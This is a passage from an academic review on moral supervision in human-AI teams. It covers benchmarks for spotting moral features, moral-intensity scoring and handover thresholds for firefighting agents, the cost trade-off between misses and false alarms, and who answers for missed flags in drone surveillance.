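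A more serious problem is that averaging can hide the loss of an important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of Ethan's visit in the clean version. In the cluttered version, nine of them have a close match at 0.9, but the tenth is missing, and its nearest neighbour is a loosely related item at 0.6. The average is (9 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.87, which is higher than any model's mean score in the study. The model would get this score even if the missing feature were the condition of the children, which is the one that matters.

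The published averages are slight evidence that some features do go missing. For GPT-5.4, features from the cluttered answers matched those in the clean answers at about 0.84 with every kind of clutter. Features from the clean answers always matched those in the cluttered ones slightly less well, at 0.82 or 0.83. We would expect this gap if a few features from the clean lists had no counterpart in the cluttered ones, but it isn't proof, because a shorter list also offers fewer chances of a good match.

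MORPH-1K provides decent evidence that irrelevant material no longer completely distracts large models. A moral supervisor needs to do better than that, because a single feature it misses can be the whole reason a situation needed attention.

### Whether the lists are right to begin with

Checking whether a model has identified the right considerations requires a trusted list of them. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts, most with doctorates, write 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas. About 39% of the criteria concern identifying relevant considerations. A second expert reviewed each set of criteria, and a language model then assessed which criteria other models met in their reasoning.

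Models met between 32% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 69% (Qwen3-235B) of the identification criteria. GPT-5 met 56% and Claude Opus 4.1 met 53%. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Flash discussed whether to use AI in mental health care but did not mention the patients.

The experts wrote at least 20 criteria per case, more than most good answers would cover. High-quality answers of about 500 words by other experts averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 on the full set of criteria, where a perfect answer would get 1, so GPT-5's score does not show that it misses nearly half of what matters. For some commercial models, including GPT-5, the researchers could grade only a summary of the reasoning. Small models sometimes scored higher than larger ones from the same family, and Chiu and colleagues suspect this is because the small models spell out more of their thinking.

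Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had to list considerations while the models had to write an analysis. (Seth Lazar also worked on the 2025 study and MORPH-1K.) They gave the models the philosophers' task in 100 of the cases and checked how much of the human lists the models' lists captured:

| Model | Asked to list considerations | Asked for an open-ended analysis |
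|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar infer that models can identify most of the moral considerations but leave some out of an ordinary answer. This inference seems right, though limited, and it suggests that a moral supervisor should ask for a list of considerations.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution. Llama 3.2 3B, the small model whose choices shifted most in Shaw and colleagues' experiment, produced a list that scored within eight points of Claude Opus 4.6's. Almost any language model may now be able to list moral considerations, or the test may be lenient, since the judge only has to find the same underlying point somewhere in a long list.

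The models also added many considerations. In a set of 100 cases, considerations that appeared only in the models' lists outnumbered those that appeared only in the philosophers' by 2.26 to 1. Zhu and Lazar treat these additions as things the philosophers left out. In a team, somebody has to read them all, and Ethan's manager might not want a system that lists the children ninth out of twenty-five considerations.

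Even if a model lists all the morally relevant considerations, it may not base its answer on them. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They regard evidence of competence as critical for predicting a model's future behaviour. UAB, one co-author's university, gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example of a decision where people would need to know whether a model has this competence.

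MORPH-1K covers only half of this standard. It tests whether a model's answer stays the same when irrelevant facts change, but not whether the answer changes when a relevant fact does. If the women of the Patel family had asked to keep the caring work, the model should no longer list the pressure on them, or should at least describe it differently. A model that still listed it unchanged would be reacting to the general theme of women and unpaid care instead of the facts of the case.

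### Why the 2025 and 2026 results can both hold

| | *Discerning What Matters*, second experiment | Shaw and colleagues | MORPH-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Models against people | A model against itself | A model against itself |
| Measure | Which answer assessors preferred | Choices and verdicts | Similarity between lists of features |
| Clutter | Irrelevant details within the story | Text or pictures before the case | Text before the story, details within it, or an earlier chat |
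| Morally loaded wording | Removed | Left in | Left in, and favoured when choosing stories |
| Models | Six, all available by mid-2025 | Mostly very small | Eight from early 2026 |

A model can perform worse than people and still be stable. If it missed the children in a plain account of Ethan's visit, and missed them again after someone added the train and the rain, it would do worse than a careful person in the 2025 experiment but pass the later test.

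The wording of the stories probably explains more than the amount of clutter. When the MORPH-1K researchers chose their 1,000 stories, they preferred those with the strongest moral vocabulary, and when they added details, they told GPT-5.4 not to change the existing wording. The Patel story ends by saying explicitly that Anika must decide whether respect for family structures is an obligation or whether loyalty can mean revising inherited roles. Adding details such as ticking clocks doesn't hide that sentence. In the 2025 stories, the researchers had removed such language, so the reader had to work out the moral meaning of details such as thin children in worn clothes.

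The models also improved between the two studies, and those from 2026 might do as well as people on Ethan's story. Neither paper can separate this explanation from the one about wording. Testing current models on plainly worded stories in the style of the 2025 study could separate the two. The stories would have to be new, because the original 12 are now public and may be in the models' training data.

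Plain wording is the more realistic condition for human-agent teams. A drone's log is more likely to record a stationary person at a doorway than an intrusion on someone's privacy, and a patient's file may note only that the patient declined a procedure. MORPH-1K's good results come from stories in which the moral content is explicit, as it seldom is in such records.

### What the question gives away

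The user prompt in MORPH-1K is "What are the morally relevant features in the following story?" In the 2025 experiments, the researchers told the models that the questions would concern moral aspects of a story, and labelled the boxes on the human questionnaire "Type a morally relevant feature here". These tasks therefore test whether respondents can say why a situation is a moral one, not whether they can recognise it as one.

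Jordan made the same criticism of tests that tell people they are about ethics. Such prompting can make a large difference. The travel agents that booked bullfights did much better once their instructions mentioned concern for animals. Even on cases that everyone knows to be moral dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar raised the frontier models' scores by 12 to 20 points just by changing what they asked for. High scores on these tests are evidence of how well a model can identify moral dimensions after something else has alerted it to a moral issue.

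A designer could try to get round this by asking the model at every step of a task, but a request for all the morally relevant features encourages the model to come up with some. Every story in MORPH-1K had to contain a clear moral tension, and MoReBench consists of dilemmas, so neither includes a case where the right answer is an empty list. A model that also found moral significance in routine events, such as a drone recharging its battery, could do very well on both. The results therefore don't show how many false alarms the same models would raise on an ordinary shift.

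A test of recognition would leave the word "moral" out of the prompt and mix sensitive cases with ordinary ones. Researchers could ask a model to write up Ethan's home visit for the cat shelter's records, along with fifty visits to homes where nothing is wrong. They could then count how often the report mentions the children's condition, and how often the model raises a false concern about another home, for example because the family has a lot of boxes.

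## Deciding whether the stakes are significant enough

A supervisor that has listed everything at stake in a situation still has to decide whether the stakes are serious enough to stop for. People usually decide this by whether something feels serious, but a machine needs an explicit test, and somebody has to choose the threshold.

### What makes an issue seem serious

The management scholar Thomas Jones argued in 1991 that how people handle an ethical issue depends on the issue as well as the person. According to *Putting the Pieces Back Together* (Moores, Smith and Limayem, 2018), Jones objected that earlier models of ethical decision-making could not distinguish releasing a dangerous product from stealing office supplies. He called the missing factor moral intensity and divided it into six components.

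*Moral Intensity* (Kusyk and Schwartz, 2025) reviews 125 empirical papers on these components and classifies them by the effect each component had on four stages of ethical decision-making: awareness, judgement, intention and behaviour. The last column gives the review's overall finding.

| Component | An issue is more intense if | Association with ethical decision-making |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | The total harm or benefit is larger | Consistent |
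| Social consensus | More people agree that the act is wrong, or that it is good | Consistent |
| Probability of effect | The act is more likely to happen and to have the expected effect | Moderate |
| Temporal immediacy | The effects will come sooner | Moderate |
| Concentration of effect | The same total harm falls on fewer people | Moderate |
| Proximity | The decision-maker feels closer to the people affected | Weak |

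"Consistent" describes how regularly studies found an association, not how large it was. Only the first of the four stages concerns seeing an issue as a moral one. Butterfield and colleagues' experiment with competitive intelligence practitioners gives more direct evidence on that stage, and it favours the same two components.

*Relative Importance Measurement of the Moral Intensity Dimensions* (2008) reached a different result for social consensus. It used a conjoint design, in which people evaluate cases that combine several components and researchers work out how much weight they gave each component. Probability, magnitude and immediacy mattered most. Social consensus was unimportant overall, although it mattered most to about 15% of respondents. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a component can consistently have an effect across studies and still count for little when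 people weigh it against a likely and imminent harm.

The components may not be separate either. In *The Effect of Moral Intensity on Ethical Judgment*, magnitude, probability and immediacy formed a single factor. That factor and social consensus affected how unethical people judged an act to be, while proximity did not. Moores and colleagues go further and treat intensity as a single construct. In their model, intensity strongly triggered moral judgement, and moral recognition was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for intensity. People may therefore respond to how serious something is without first classifying it as a moral matter, which would make Sternberg's second and third steps harder to separate.

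All these studies describe what people find serious, which can differ from what is serious. A harm ten years away may be as grave as one that happens tomorrow, but people seem to respond somewhat more readily to the sooner one. A detector trained on their ratings would learn to discount delayed harm too.

Social consensus creates a bigger difficulty, because a team that took agreement as a sign that something deserves deliberation would spend its time on settled questions and pass over open ones. For example, nearly everyone agrees that a firefighter shouldn't steal a victim's jewellery, so nobody needs to deliberate about it. People disagree about whether to send two firefighters into a failing building for one victim, and their disagreement is a reason to deliberate.

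### A score for burning buildings

Verhagen and colleagues made the third step a numerical calculation for their simulated firefighting teams. They worked with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade and asked expert firefighters which features matter most in each of four decisions. They then described two versions of each decision to 54 survey participants, who rated the moral sensitivity of each version from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme). Participants also said which changes to the features would have changed their rating, and how comfortable they would feel if the artificial agent made the decision.

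The researchers used the survey's 1,153 data points to fit four linear regressions, one for each decision. A linear regression finds the weights that bring a sum of features as close as possible to the ratings. One of the firefighters' features, how long the fire had been burning, did not significantly predict the ratings, so the researchers dropped it.

In the resulting formulas, M is the sensitivity score and R is the estimated number of minutes until the building collapses:

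| Decision | Formula for M |
|---|---|
| Deployment: keep searching for victims, or switch to containing the fire | 0.37 + 3.74 if the number of victims is unknown, 4.63 if there is one, 4.65 if there are several + 0.002R + 0.39 if the fire source is unknown |
| Extinguish the fire first, or evacuate people first | 2.20 + 0.31 per victim − 0.41 if smoke spreads at normal speed, 2.22 if slowly + 1.73 if the fire source is unknown |
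| Send in firefighters to locate the fire source | 3.58 + 2.27 if it is unclear whether there are victims, 3.76 if there is one, 3.26 if there are several − 0.020R − 0.61 if the temperature is above the safety limit, 1.48 if below |
| Send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim | 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D |

In the rescue formula, T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if the victim is far from it.

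The researchers also needed a score above which a person should decide. They fitted another regression to predict comfort with the agent deciding from sensitivity. Comfort turned negative at a score of 4.2, which they treated as the appropriate threshold. For their 72-person experiment, they gave a less autonomous agent a threshold below this, at 3.5, and a more autonomous agent one above it, at 5.0.

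Suppose that a building is hotter than the safety limit and the victim is far from the fire source, so T and D are both zero:

| Minutes to collapse | Score | Less autonomous agent (3.5) | More autonomous agent (5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.47 − 3.00 = 3.47 | Decides | Decides |
| 40 | 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47 | Hands over | Decides |
| 20 | 6.47 − 1.00 = 5.47 | Hands over | Hands over |

The less autonomous agent starts to hand over with about 59 minutes left, and the more autonomous one with about 29. Each simulated minute took six seconds, so this gap of about 30 minutes would last about three minutes in real time. The first row illustrates the formula more than the experiment, because the simulated temperature did not pass the safety limit until 50 minutes were left.

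If the temperature is below the limit, the score can't rise above 6.47 − 1.91 = 4.56. The more autonomous agent would then always decide for itself whether to send someone in for a critically injured victim, however close the building was to collapse.

### What the score measures

The score depends little on the number of lives at risk. In the deployment formula, one victim adds 4.63 points on a six-point scale and several victims add 4.65. In the formula for locating the fire, several victims add half a point less than one victim. Only the formula for extinguishing or evacuating counts victims individually, and there an unknown fire source adds as much to the score as five or six extra victims. The rescue formula has no term for the number of people.

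Under Jones's magnitude component, an act that injures 1,000 people has a greater magnitude than one that injures 10 in the same way. But Bartels and Burnett (2011) found that the proportion of people saved also influences choices between rescue programmes. In their example, one programme would save 60 of 240 people in danger and the other 50 of 100, so the first saves more people but the second saves a larger share. They found that the size of the influence depends on how people picture those at risk.

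The survey's design suggests another explanation for the nearly equal weights for one and several victims. In the deployment cases it described, the number of people in the building was either zero or unclear, so these weights presumably come from cases that the participants altered themselves. The survey asked people who had given a low rating when they would have rated the situation above 4. "If somebody were inside" and "if several people were inside" are both natural answers, and they place the case above 4 without giving an exact rating. Such answers could produce nearly equal weights even among people who care a great deal about how many lives are at risk.

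The model seems to depend heavily on the cases that participants altered. If 54 people each rated eight described cases, those ratings make up only 432 of the 1,153 data points. The survey also set the time to collapse at 30 minutes in every rescue case it described, so the effect of R in the rescue formula must depend on the participants' alterations too. That effect accounts for the whole difference between 3.47 and 5.47 in the example above.

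A score that ignores the number of people at risk can still be a reasonable trigger, because if one life is enough to warrant moral reasoning, the score doesn't need to rise for a second. But when an operator receives two handovers at once, nearly equal scores give no reason to attend first to the building with ten people in it.

The score also seems to reflect how hard a decision is. In the formula for locating the fire, it is highest when the temperature is close to the safety limit, and lower when the building is cooler or hotter. Difficulty can explain this pattern, because the guidelines favour entering a cool building and staying out of a very hot one, and leave most room for judgement in between. If the score reflected only the amount at stake, it would probably keep rising with the temperature, since a hotter building is more dangerous for the firefighters. A low score may therefore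 mean that little is at stake, or that a great deal is at stake but the answer is obvious.

Uncertainty about victims also lowers the score, which is more troubling. When the number of victims is unknown, the deployment score can reach at most 4.80, even with the full 150 minutes left and an unknown fire source. The more autonomous agent therefore always keeps the decision then, but hands it over once one victim is known. Yet a team that calls off a search without knowing whether people are inside could abandon someone.

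### Adding features up

In a sum, each feature has the same effect whatever the other features are. In the formula for locating the fire, each minute closer to collapse adds 0.02 whether the building is empty or has people in it. In the rescue formula, going from 60 minutes to 50 adds as much as going from 20 to 10, although the later ten minutes may decide whether a rescue is possible. With less than about nine minutes left, the rescue formula can exceed 6, the top of the scale. Particularists would reject this kind of sum in principle, but these problems give other people reason to doubt it here too.

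Addition also lets a high value on one feature make up for a low value on another. *Moral Intensity Dimension Ratings Across Clinical Vignettes* rates 12 medical cases from 1 to 5 on each of Jones's components and adds the ratings. The first case scores only 2 for magnitude and 1 for concentration, but its other ratings bring the total to 20 out of 30, or 67%. A grave harm that is unlikely, delayed and remote could easily score lower. For example, if it were rated 5 for magnitude and 2 for everything else, it would total 15, or 50%.

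Multiplying magnitude by probability would be closer to the usual calculation of expected harm, in which a 10% chance of ten deaths counts as much as one certain death. Another option is to flag every case in which at least one component is extreme, such as any threat to life. This prevents low scores on the other components from averaging out a grave harm, but it produces more flags.

The strongest reason to keep a sum is that people can inspect it. Anyone who reads the four formulas can see that they sometimes give several victims less weight than one, and can object. A sum also let the firefighting agents easily show how much each feature had raised or lowered the score from its average. A more flexible model might fit the ratings better, but it would reproduce any flaws in those ratings without anyone being able to see them.

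### Comfort as a standard

The 4.2 threshold is the score at which average comfort is neutral. If individual answers spread evenly around the average, about half of the participants would be uncomfortable with the agent deciding at that score, and some would be uncomfortable at much lower scores. A team that wanted nine in ten people to be comfortable would need a lower threshold.

Comfort also depends on what people think of the machine. If people grew used to firefighting robots, they would become more comfortable and the threshold would rise, although the victims would have just as much at stake as before. Greater comfort might be a good reason to let the robot decide more often, but it wouldn't make the same situations less significant.

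This design uses one threshold to decide both whether the stakes warrant moral reasoning and whether a person should do that reasoning. Only the first decision belongs to the third step of moral supervision. A rescue with a score of 4.9 surely warrants moral reasoning whoever decides, but the more autonomous agent makes the decision itself by applying its programmed rules. An agent with separate thresholds could reason more carefully about moderately sensitive situations and pass only the most sensitive ones to a person.

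It also matters whose comfort is used to set the threshold. Verhagen and colleagues don't identify the 54 participants as firefighters, and people who rate a written description at leisure may judge differently from those who have to enter the building or are trapped in it. The researchers acknowledge that there is no absolute ground truth about when a person should take over, and defend 4.2 because it is based on human judgements rather than an arbitrary choice. That defence doesn't apply to 3.5 and 5.0, which they chose partly because they were convenient numbers about equally far from 4.2. Those values are suitable for an experiment that compares two agents, but the way they were chosen gives a fire service no reason to adopt either one.

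### The costs of misses and false alarms

Decision theory offers another way to set a threshold, which starts from the consequences of getting it wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a situation is morally sensitive, C<sub>miss</sub> the cost of leaving a sensitive situation unflagged, and C<sub>false</sub> the cost of flagging an ordinary one. If the supervisor flags the situation, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C<sub>false</sub>. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × C<sub>miss</sub>. Flagging is cheaper when

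*p* > C<sub>false</sub> / (C<sub>false</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>).

If a miss is, for example, 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a situation is a 1/21 (about 5%) probability that it is morally sensitive. The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and about 1% if a miss is 100 times as bad. Conversely, a team that flags only situations it considers more likely than not to be sensitive is treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm, even if no one on the team would say so.

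This simple version leaves out the time someone has to spend on a correct flag and the chance that they still decide badly. If people prevented the harm in only half of the correctly flagged cases, flagging them would be worth about half as much, and the threshold in the 20-to-1 example would rise to a little over 9%.

The harm of a miss also depends on what is at stake. A 1% chance that someone will die may justify a flag even if a 30% chance of mild embarrassment does not. The firefighting score's treatment of unknown victims looks weakest here. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people are in the building, and that leaving the decision to the agent when they are there is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary handover. The flagging rule would then require a handover, but the more autonomous agent would keep the decision.

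Designers can't use the firefighting score as *p*, because a score of 4.2 out of 6 doesn't mean a 70% chance that the situation is sensitive. To convert scores into probabilities, they would need a large set of past situations that people had reviewed carefully, so they could calculate what share of the situations at each score the reviewers had judged sensitive. Where reviewers disagree about values instead of facts, as they might about the man at the doorway, *p* would partly reflect how divided they are, and more information from the scene wouldn't settle the disagreement.

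Some people will object to weighing misses against false alarms at all, because a violated right and an operator's lost minute are not amounts of the same thing. A team can respect that objection by requiring a flag for certain stakes, such as any threat to life, however many false alarms result. But the supervisor will often be unsure whether such a threat exists. Unless it flags every situation with the slightest chance of one, it still needs a probability threshold below which it does not raise a flag.

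### How rare cases change what a flag means

When sensitive situations are rare, most flags are false, as in the earlier example of a screen. The flagging rule can still justify such flags, as another set of invented numbers shows. Out of 1,000 situations, 20 are morally sensitive, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 18 | 2 | 20 |
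| Ordinary | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flags, about 16%, are real. An operator who checks them will usually find nothing and may conclude that the detector is broken. At the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 1.8% for more than half of the flags to be real.

However, the detector performs as the flagging rule requires. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, any situation with more than about a 5% chance of being sensitive should be flagged. The flagged situations have a 16% chance on average, and the unflagged ones about 0.2%. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the detector's errors add up to 98 + (2 × 20) = 138 units, compared with 400 for having no detector and 980 for flagging everything.

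A stricter detector might catch 70% of the sensitive situations and wrongly flag only 2% of the ordinary ones. It would miss 6 real cases and raise about 20 false alarms, for a total penalty of about 140. The two detectors' total penalties are almost equal, but the stricter one gives the operator about 34 flags to check instead of 116.

The comparison changes if false alarms affect how people treat real flags. Suppose the first detector's operator grows tired of false alarms and dismisses half of the 18 real flags. The team then misses 11 sensitive situations instead of 2, and the total loss rises from 138 to 318. The flagging rule leaves out this effect because it counts each false alarm separately and equally. Designers would have to measure how operators respond to repeated flags before they could tell which detector is better.

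### Who may set the threshold

Setting a threshold decides in advance who will handle many situations. When the threshold rose from 3.5 to 5.0, a firefighting agent went from passing most decisions to people to making most of them itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues count delegating a decision as a moral decision in itself, so on their view, whoever chooses the threshold makes a moral decision about every situation below it. Meaningful human control would then require that this person understands the threshold's effects and can answer for them.

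The team that uses the system has an obvious claim to set the threshold because it knows the work, but it also has an interest in setting it high. In drone surveillance, operators lose time to false alarms, while people outside the team bear most of the harm from misses. The interests of the two groups align better in a fire, where a needless handover may keep a victim waiting. That delay also makes false alarms more harmful, which justifies a higher threshold than in drone surveillance.

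A team's sense of what is serious isn't neutral either. *Comparative Analysis of Jones’ and Kelley’s Ethical Decision-Making Models* (2014) compared two models of ethical decision-making and concluded that moral intensity is a subjective perception, influenced by organisational factors, and has no objective existence. This goes too far if it means that nothing is at stake until someone in an organisation thinks so. But it is a reason to doubt a threshold that a police force or fire service bases only on its own staff's ratings, because those ratings may reflect the habits that a supervisor should catch.

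The flagging rule helps to divide the work. Engineers and experienced operators are best placed to estimate how likely a situation is to be sensitive, since that depends largely on facts they can check against past cases. Technical skill gives nobody special authority to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because that is a value judgement. Commanders, public authorities and people who might appear on the drone's screen or need rescuing should all be heard on it.

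Whoever sets the threshold also has to decide whether the operator may change it during a mission. A busy operator has good reason to raise it, because each false alarm takes attention from other tasks. But the stakes may also be highest during a busy period, and the screen won't show the operator which situations the higher threshold has filtered out. A fire service could allow changes within fixed limits and have the software record the new threshold and every situation that the old one would have flagged.

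## Who in the team does the moral supervision

During a mission, either a person or a machine has to watch for morally sensitive situations. In 2020, van der Waa and colleagues set out four ways to arrange this, each written as a team design pattern, a reusable description of who does which work in a team and when that work passes to another member.

### Four ways to divide the work

The table gives each pattern a short name, with the paper's own name in brackets.

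| Pattern | Who watches for moral stakes | Who starts the handover | What each member must be able to do | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full watch ("human moral decision maker") | The person, who also monitors the task | The person | The person must predict sensitive decisions in time. The agent must be able to stop and resume at any moment. | The person has too much to follow, or too little to stay alert |
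| Morals-only watch ("supported moral decision-making") | The person | The person | As above, and the agent must also explain the moral context when interrupted | The person lacks the context to notice, or the explanation biases the decision |
| Standby ("coactive moral decision-making") | The agent | The agent | The person must be available. The agent must detect sensitive situations, brief the person and support the decision. | The agent misses a situation, the handover takes too long, or the agent's account biases the person |
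| Autonomous ("autonomous moral decision-making") | The agent | Nobody | People must state their values. The agent must apply them faithfully and do everything else. | The stated values are incomplete or out of date |

When a person keeps full watch, the machine needs no moral competence, but the supervision depends entirely on that person's attention. Operators lose track when many drones are in the air, and may then profile or warn people too often or too seldom. On a quiet shift, they may become drowsy or distracted.

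The machine must be more capable if the operator watches only for moral issues. Even a drone that can't detect moral stakes by itself needs enough information about morality to select which facts to explain after the operator interrupts it.

In the standby pattern, the person can do unrelated work until the agent calls them. Verhagen and colleagues' firefighting agents come close to this pattern, using a sensitivity score to detect morally sensitive situations.

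In the autonomous pattern, people state their values beforehand and step in again only to update them. Any decision can then be traced back to those stated values, provided that people stated them adequately and the agent's model reflects them. Van der Waa and colleagues called this pattern impossible with the technology of 2020. A language-model agent can now attempt every task in it, but the AI travel agents that booked bullfights give little reason to expect reliable results. The pattern still lists moral supervision as a separate task, so that people can check whether the agent identifies sensitive situations adequately. A drone, for example, would keep a record of what it judged sensitive, even though nobody receives an alert.

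### One flagged decision in the standby pattern

Suppose that the drone over the market square has just picked out the man at the doorway. Its operator is on standby and is writing a report about an earlier flight. The man will be out of the camera's view in 90 seconds. With invented timings, the decision might go as follows:

1. Detection takes 10 seconds. The drone is about to profile the man, classifies this as a threat to his privacy, and pauses the profiling while keeping him in view.
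2. The handover takes 35 seconds. The operator puts the report aside and learns where the drone is, what it is searching for, how far it has got and whether there are any known threats.
3. The explanation of the moral context takes 20 seconds. The drone shows that the man's behaviour matches one of its search criteria, and that profiling would record his appearance and movements although he may have done nothing wrong.
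4. The joint decision has to fit into the remaining 25 seconds. The drone may rule out options that its moral model forbids, or suggest what worked well in similar cases. The operator then decides whether to profile the man.

Most of the time has gone before anyone starts to deliberate. If the operator took 25 seconds longer to leave the report, no time would be left. Van der Waa and colleagues recognise that the handover may take too long, but their pattern doesn't specify what the agent should do in that case. The drone could give up on profiling the man, profile him anyway, or follow him until somebody answers, which also intrudes on his privacy. A team has to choose this default before the flight, and one default won't suit every case. Losing sight of a possible shoplifter does little harm, but waiting for an answer could be disastrous if the man is about to attack someone.

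An operator who had paid some attention to the drone would need a shorter briefing. *Teaming up with information agents* (2021) treats handover as a separate phase and has the person prepare for it by spending a little attention on monitoring, even when the machine is highly autonomous. That would make standby safer, but the operator would get less other work done.

A shorter explanation would also save time, but the drone would have to leave more out. "He has passed the doorway three times" and "he is walking up and down outside a clinic" could both be true, yet lead the operator to different decisions. The explanation is also likely to omit whatever the detector missed. If the drone has flagged a threat to privacy without detecting that the doorway belongs to a mosque, the operator may never consider religious freedom.

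The support in the last step can bias the operator too, because the operator may never see options that the drone has ruled out. In the surgical version of this pattern, the robot may even present limits on what the surgeon can decide. *Robots in the moral loop* cites an experiment in which people who worked with an industrial robot were more likely to favour the greater good over an inviolable moral rule. It also cites evidence that people sometimes trust moral advice from AI as much as advice from a human. However, it notes that most such studies used short interactions and dilemmas with only two options, so they are weak evidence of how strongly a drone would influence an experienced operator.

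One way to reduce the bias would be to show the operator the footage and ask for a first impression before revealing the drone's suggestion. But that takes time, and in this example the operator has only 25 seconds.

### What a second supervisor adds

Military teams already put several people in charge of one machine. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes the Reaper drone, whose pilot and sensor operator work with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Each of them may know only part of the situation, as long as the crew as a whole knows all of it. This spreads the workload, but the team gets a second chance to notice something only if two supervisors watch the same thing.

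Suppose a person misses 30% of morally sensitive situations and an agent misses 20%. If both watch everything and their misses are independent, together they miss only 6% (0.30 × 0.20). But they also raise more false alarms together than either would alone. The table assumes 1,000 situations, of which 20 are sensitive, and false-alarm rates of 5% for the person and 10% for the agent. All these numbers are illustrative.

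| Who watches | Sensitive situations flagged, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 ordinary situations |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 14 | 49 |
| The agent alone | 16 | 98 |
| Both, with independent misses | 18.8 | 142 |
| Both, when the person also misses everything the agent misses | 16 | 142 |

If the person and the agent miss situations independently of each other, adding the person to the agent catches 2.8 more situations but raises 44 more false alarms, or about 16 for each extra catch. By the earlier rule for setting thresholds, adding the person is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 16 times as bad as a false alarm. This comparison leaves out the burden of having a person watch all day.

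The last row shows that shared blind spots can remove the gain completely. Some overlap is likely, because the operator and the agent may rely on the same camera, and the agent may have learned what matters from people who share the operator's habits. Their judgements also stop being independent if the operator can see the agent's flags and takes the lack of one as reassurance. A team can avoid this last problem by having the operator record a judgement before seeing whether the agent has raised a flag.

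In the standby pattern, the person doesn't watch at all, so nobody catches the four situations the agent misses, however perceptive the person is. The person can reject false alarms and make good decisions about real ones, but wrongly dismissing real flags adds to the misses. If the person dismissed one in ten of them, the team would act on only 14.4 of the 20 situations, a miss rate of 28%.

Having someone review a random sample of the situations the agent didn't flag would often fail to reveal its misses. Here, only four of the 886 unflagged situations are sensitive. A sample of 100 would contain none of the four about 62% of the time, so even a perfect reviewer could easily conclude that the agent misses nothing. Reviews over many flights would give a better estimate of the miss rate, but they would come too late for the people affected.

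### Who answers for a missed flag

Suppose the drone profiles an innocent passer-by without flagging the decision while its operator is busy with the report. The operator doesn't know about the passer-by and, in the standby pattern, has no means of intervening.

According to Van der Waa and colleagues, an advantage of the two patterns with a human watcher is that the person is responsible for any missed moral decision. They also warn that under full watch this person may become an "ethical scapegoat" if a team applies the pattern wrongly. They don't claim the same advantage for standby. They expect standby to widen the responsibility gap, in which nobody can properly be held responsible for an outcome. They don't intend the patterns to define legal responsibility.

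Whoever controls the flag decides which choices count as moral ones. An organisation can truthfully report that a person made every flagged decision, even though its agent settled many others as routine. If the organisation also holds the operator responsible for "all moral decisions", the operator has to answer for choices that never appeared on the screen. In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues describe a related problem, the moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for faults in a system's design. Their example is a self-driving car that suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic. Unlike that driver, who learns too late that there is a decision to make, the standby operator never finds out.

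Interviews with operators might not uncover the problem, because operators cannot name a decision point they never saw. *Bad, mad, and cooked* recommends asking them at what decision points they felt responsible and what affected that feeling. Those are good questions about the decisions they knew of.

Designers of meaningful human control reply that people don't need to exercise control at the moment of the decision, because they can exercise it earlier and share it. Bosch and colleagues argue that control should come from every stage of a system's life, including the choices of the organisation that commissions it and the people who design it. They accept indirect control if the human can avert violations of moral standards and takes full responsibility for the team's decisions. On this view, it is a mistake to ask only about the operator, because a commander chose the standby pattern,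 someone set the threshold, and someone else decided that the detector was good enough.

This works well for misses that people could foresee. A commander who knows that a detector misses 20% of sensitive situations, and uses it over a crowded market anyway, can fairly be asked to justify that choice. The commander couldn't have known which passer-by the drone would profile, but accepted that it would profile someone.

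The reply is much weaker for misses that nobody foresaw. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a drone that photographs a village along a route chosen to avoid sacred buildings. If the drone met a funeral procession, for which it had no instructions, they would see a failure of anticipation that could mean a loss of meaningful human control. In the standby pattern, the drone could call a person, but only if its detector classed the procession as morally sensitive. If nobody had thought of processions when building the detector, it might well miss this one, and then both the earlier human control and the call for help would have failed.

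The same paper also rejects simply trusting that the manufacturer built the system to behave morally. Its example is a fictional small drone that uses facial recognition to hunt down a person. It argues that the manufacturer and the certification agency can't have made the moral decision, because they were too far from the event and didn't know its specifics. A missed flag over a village is usually far less serious, but the detector's developers knew just as little about the procession.

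Bosch and colleagues' own condition is also a problem, since a person who can't intervene can't avert a violation. A designer could formally meet the condition by giving the standby operator a live picture and a stop button, but an operator who is writing a report would have no reason to press the button. For the button to be useful, the operator would have to watch the picture, and the team would again rely on a human watch.

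A written allocation of responsibility would still help. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes that a concept of operations, the document that describes how a team will use its robots, should define when a robot must flag a morally fraught situation and what users, commanders, technicians and manufacturers are each responsible for. For the standby pattern, it is fairest for operators to answer for flagged decisions and for those who chose the detector and its threshold to answer for its misses. This protects operators from being blamed by default. It doesn't mean that anyone had control over the procession case, and a team that finds such cases intolerable shouldn't use standby where they are likely.

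### What soldiers and experts made of military designs

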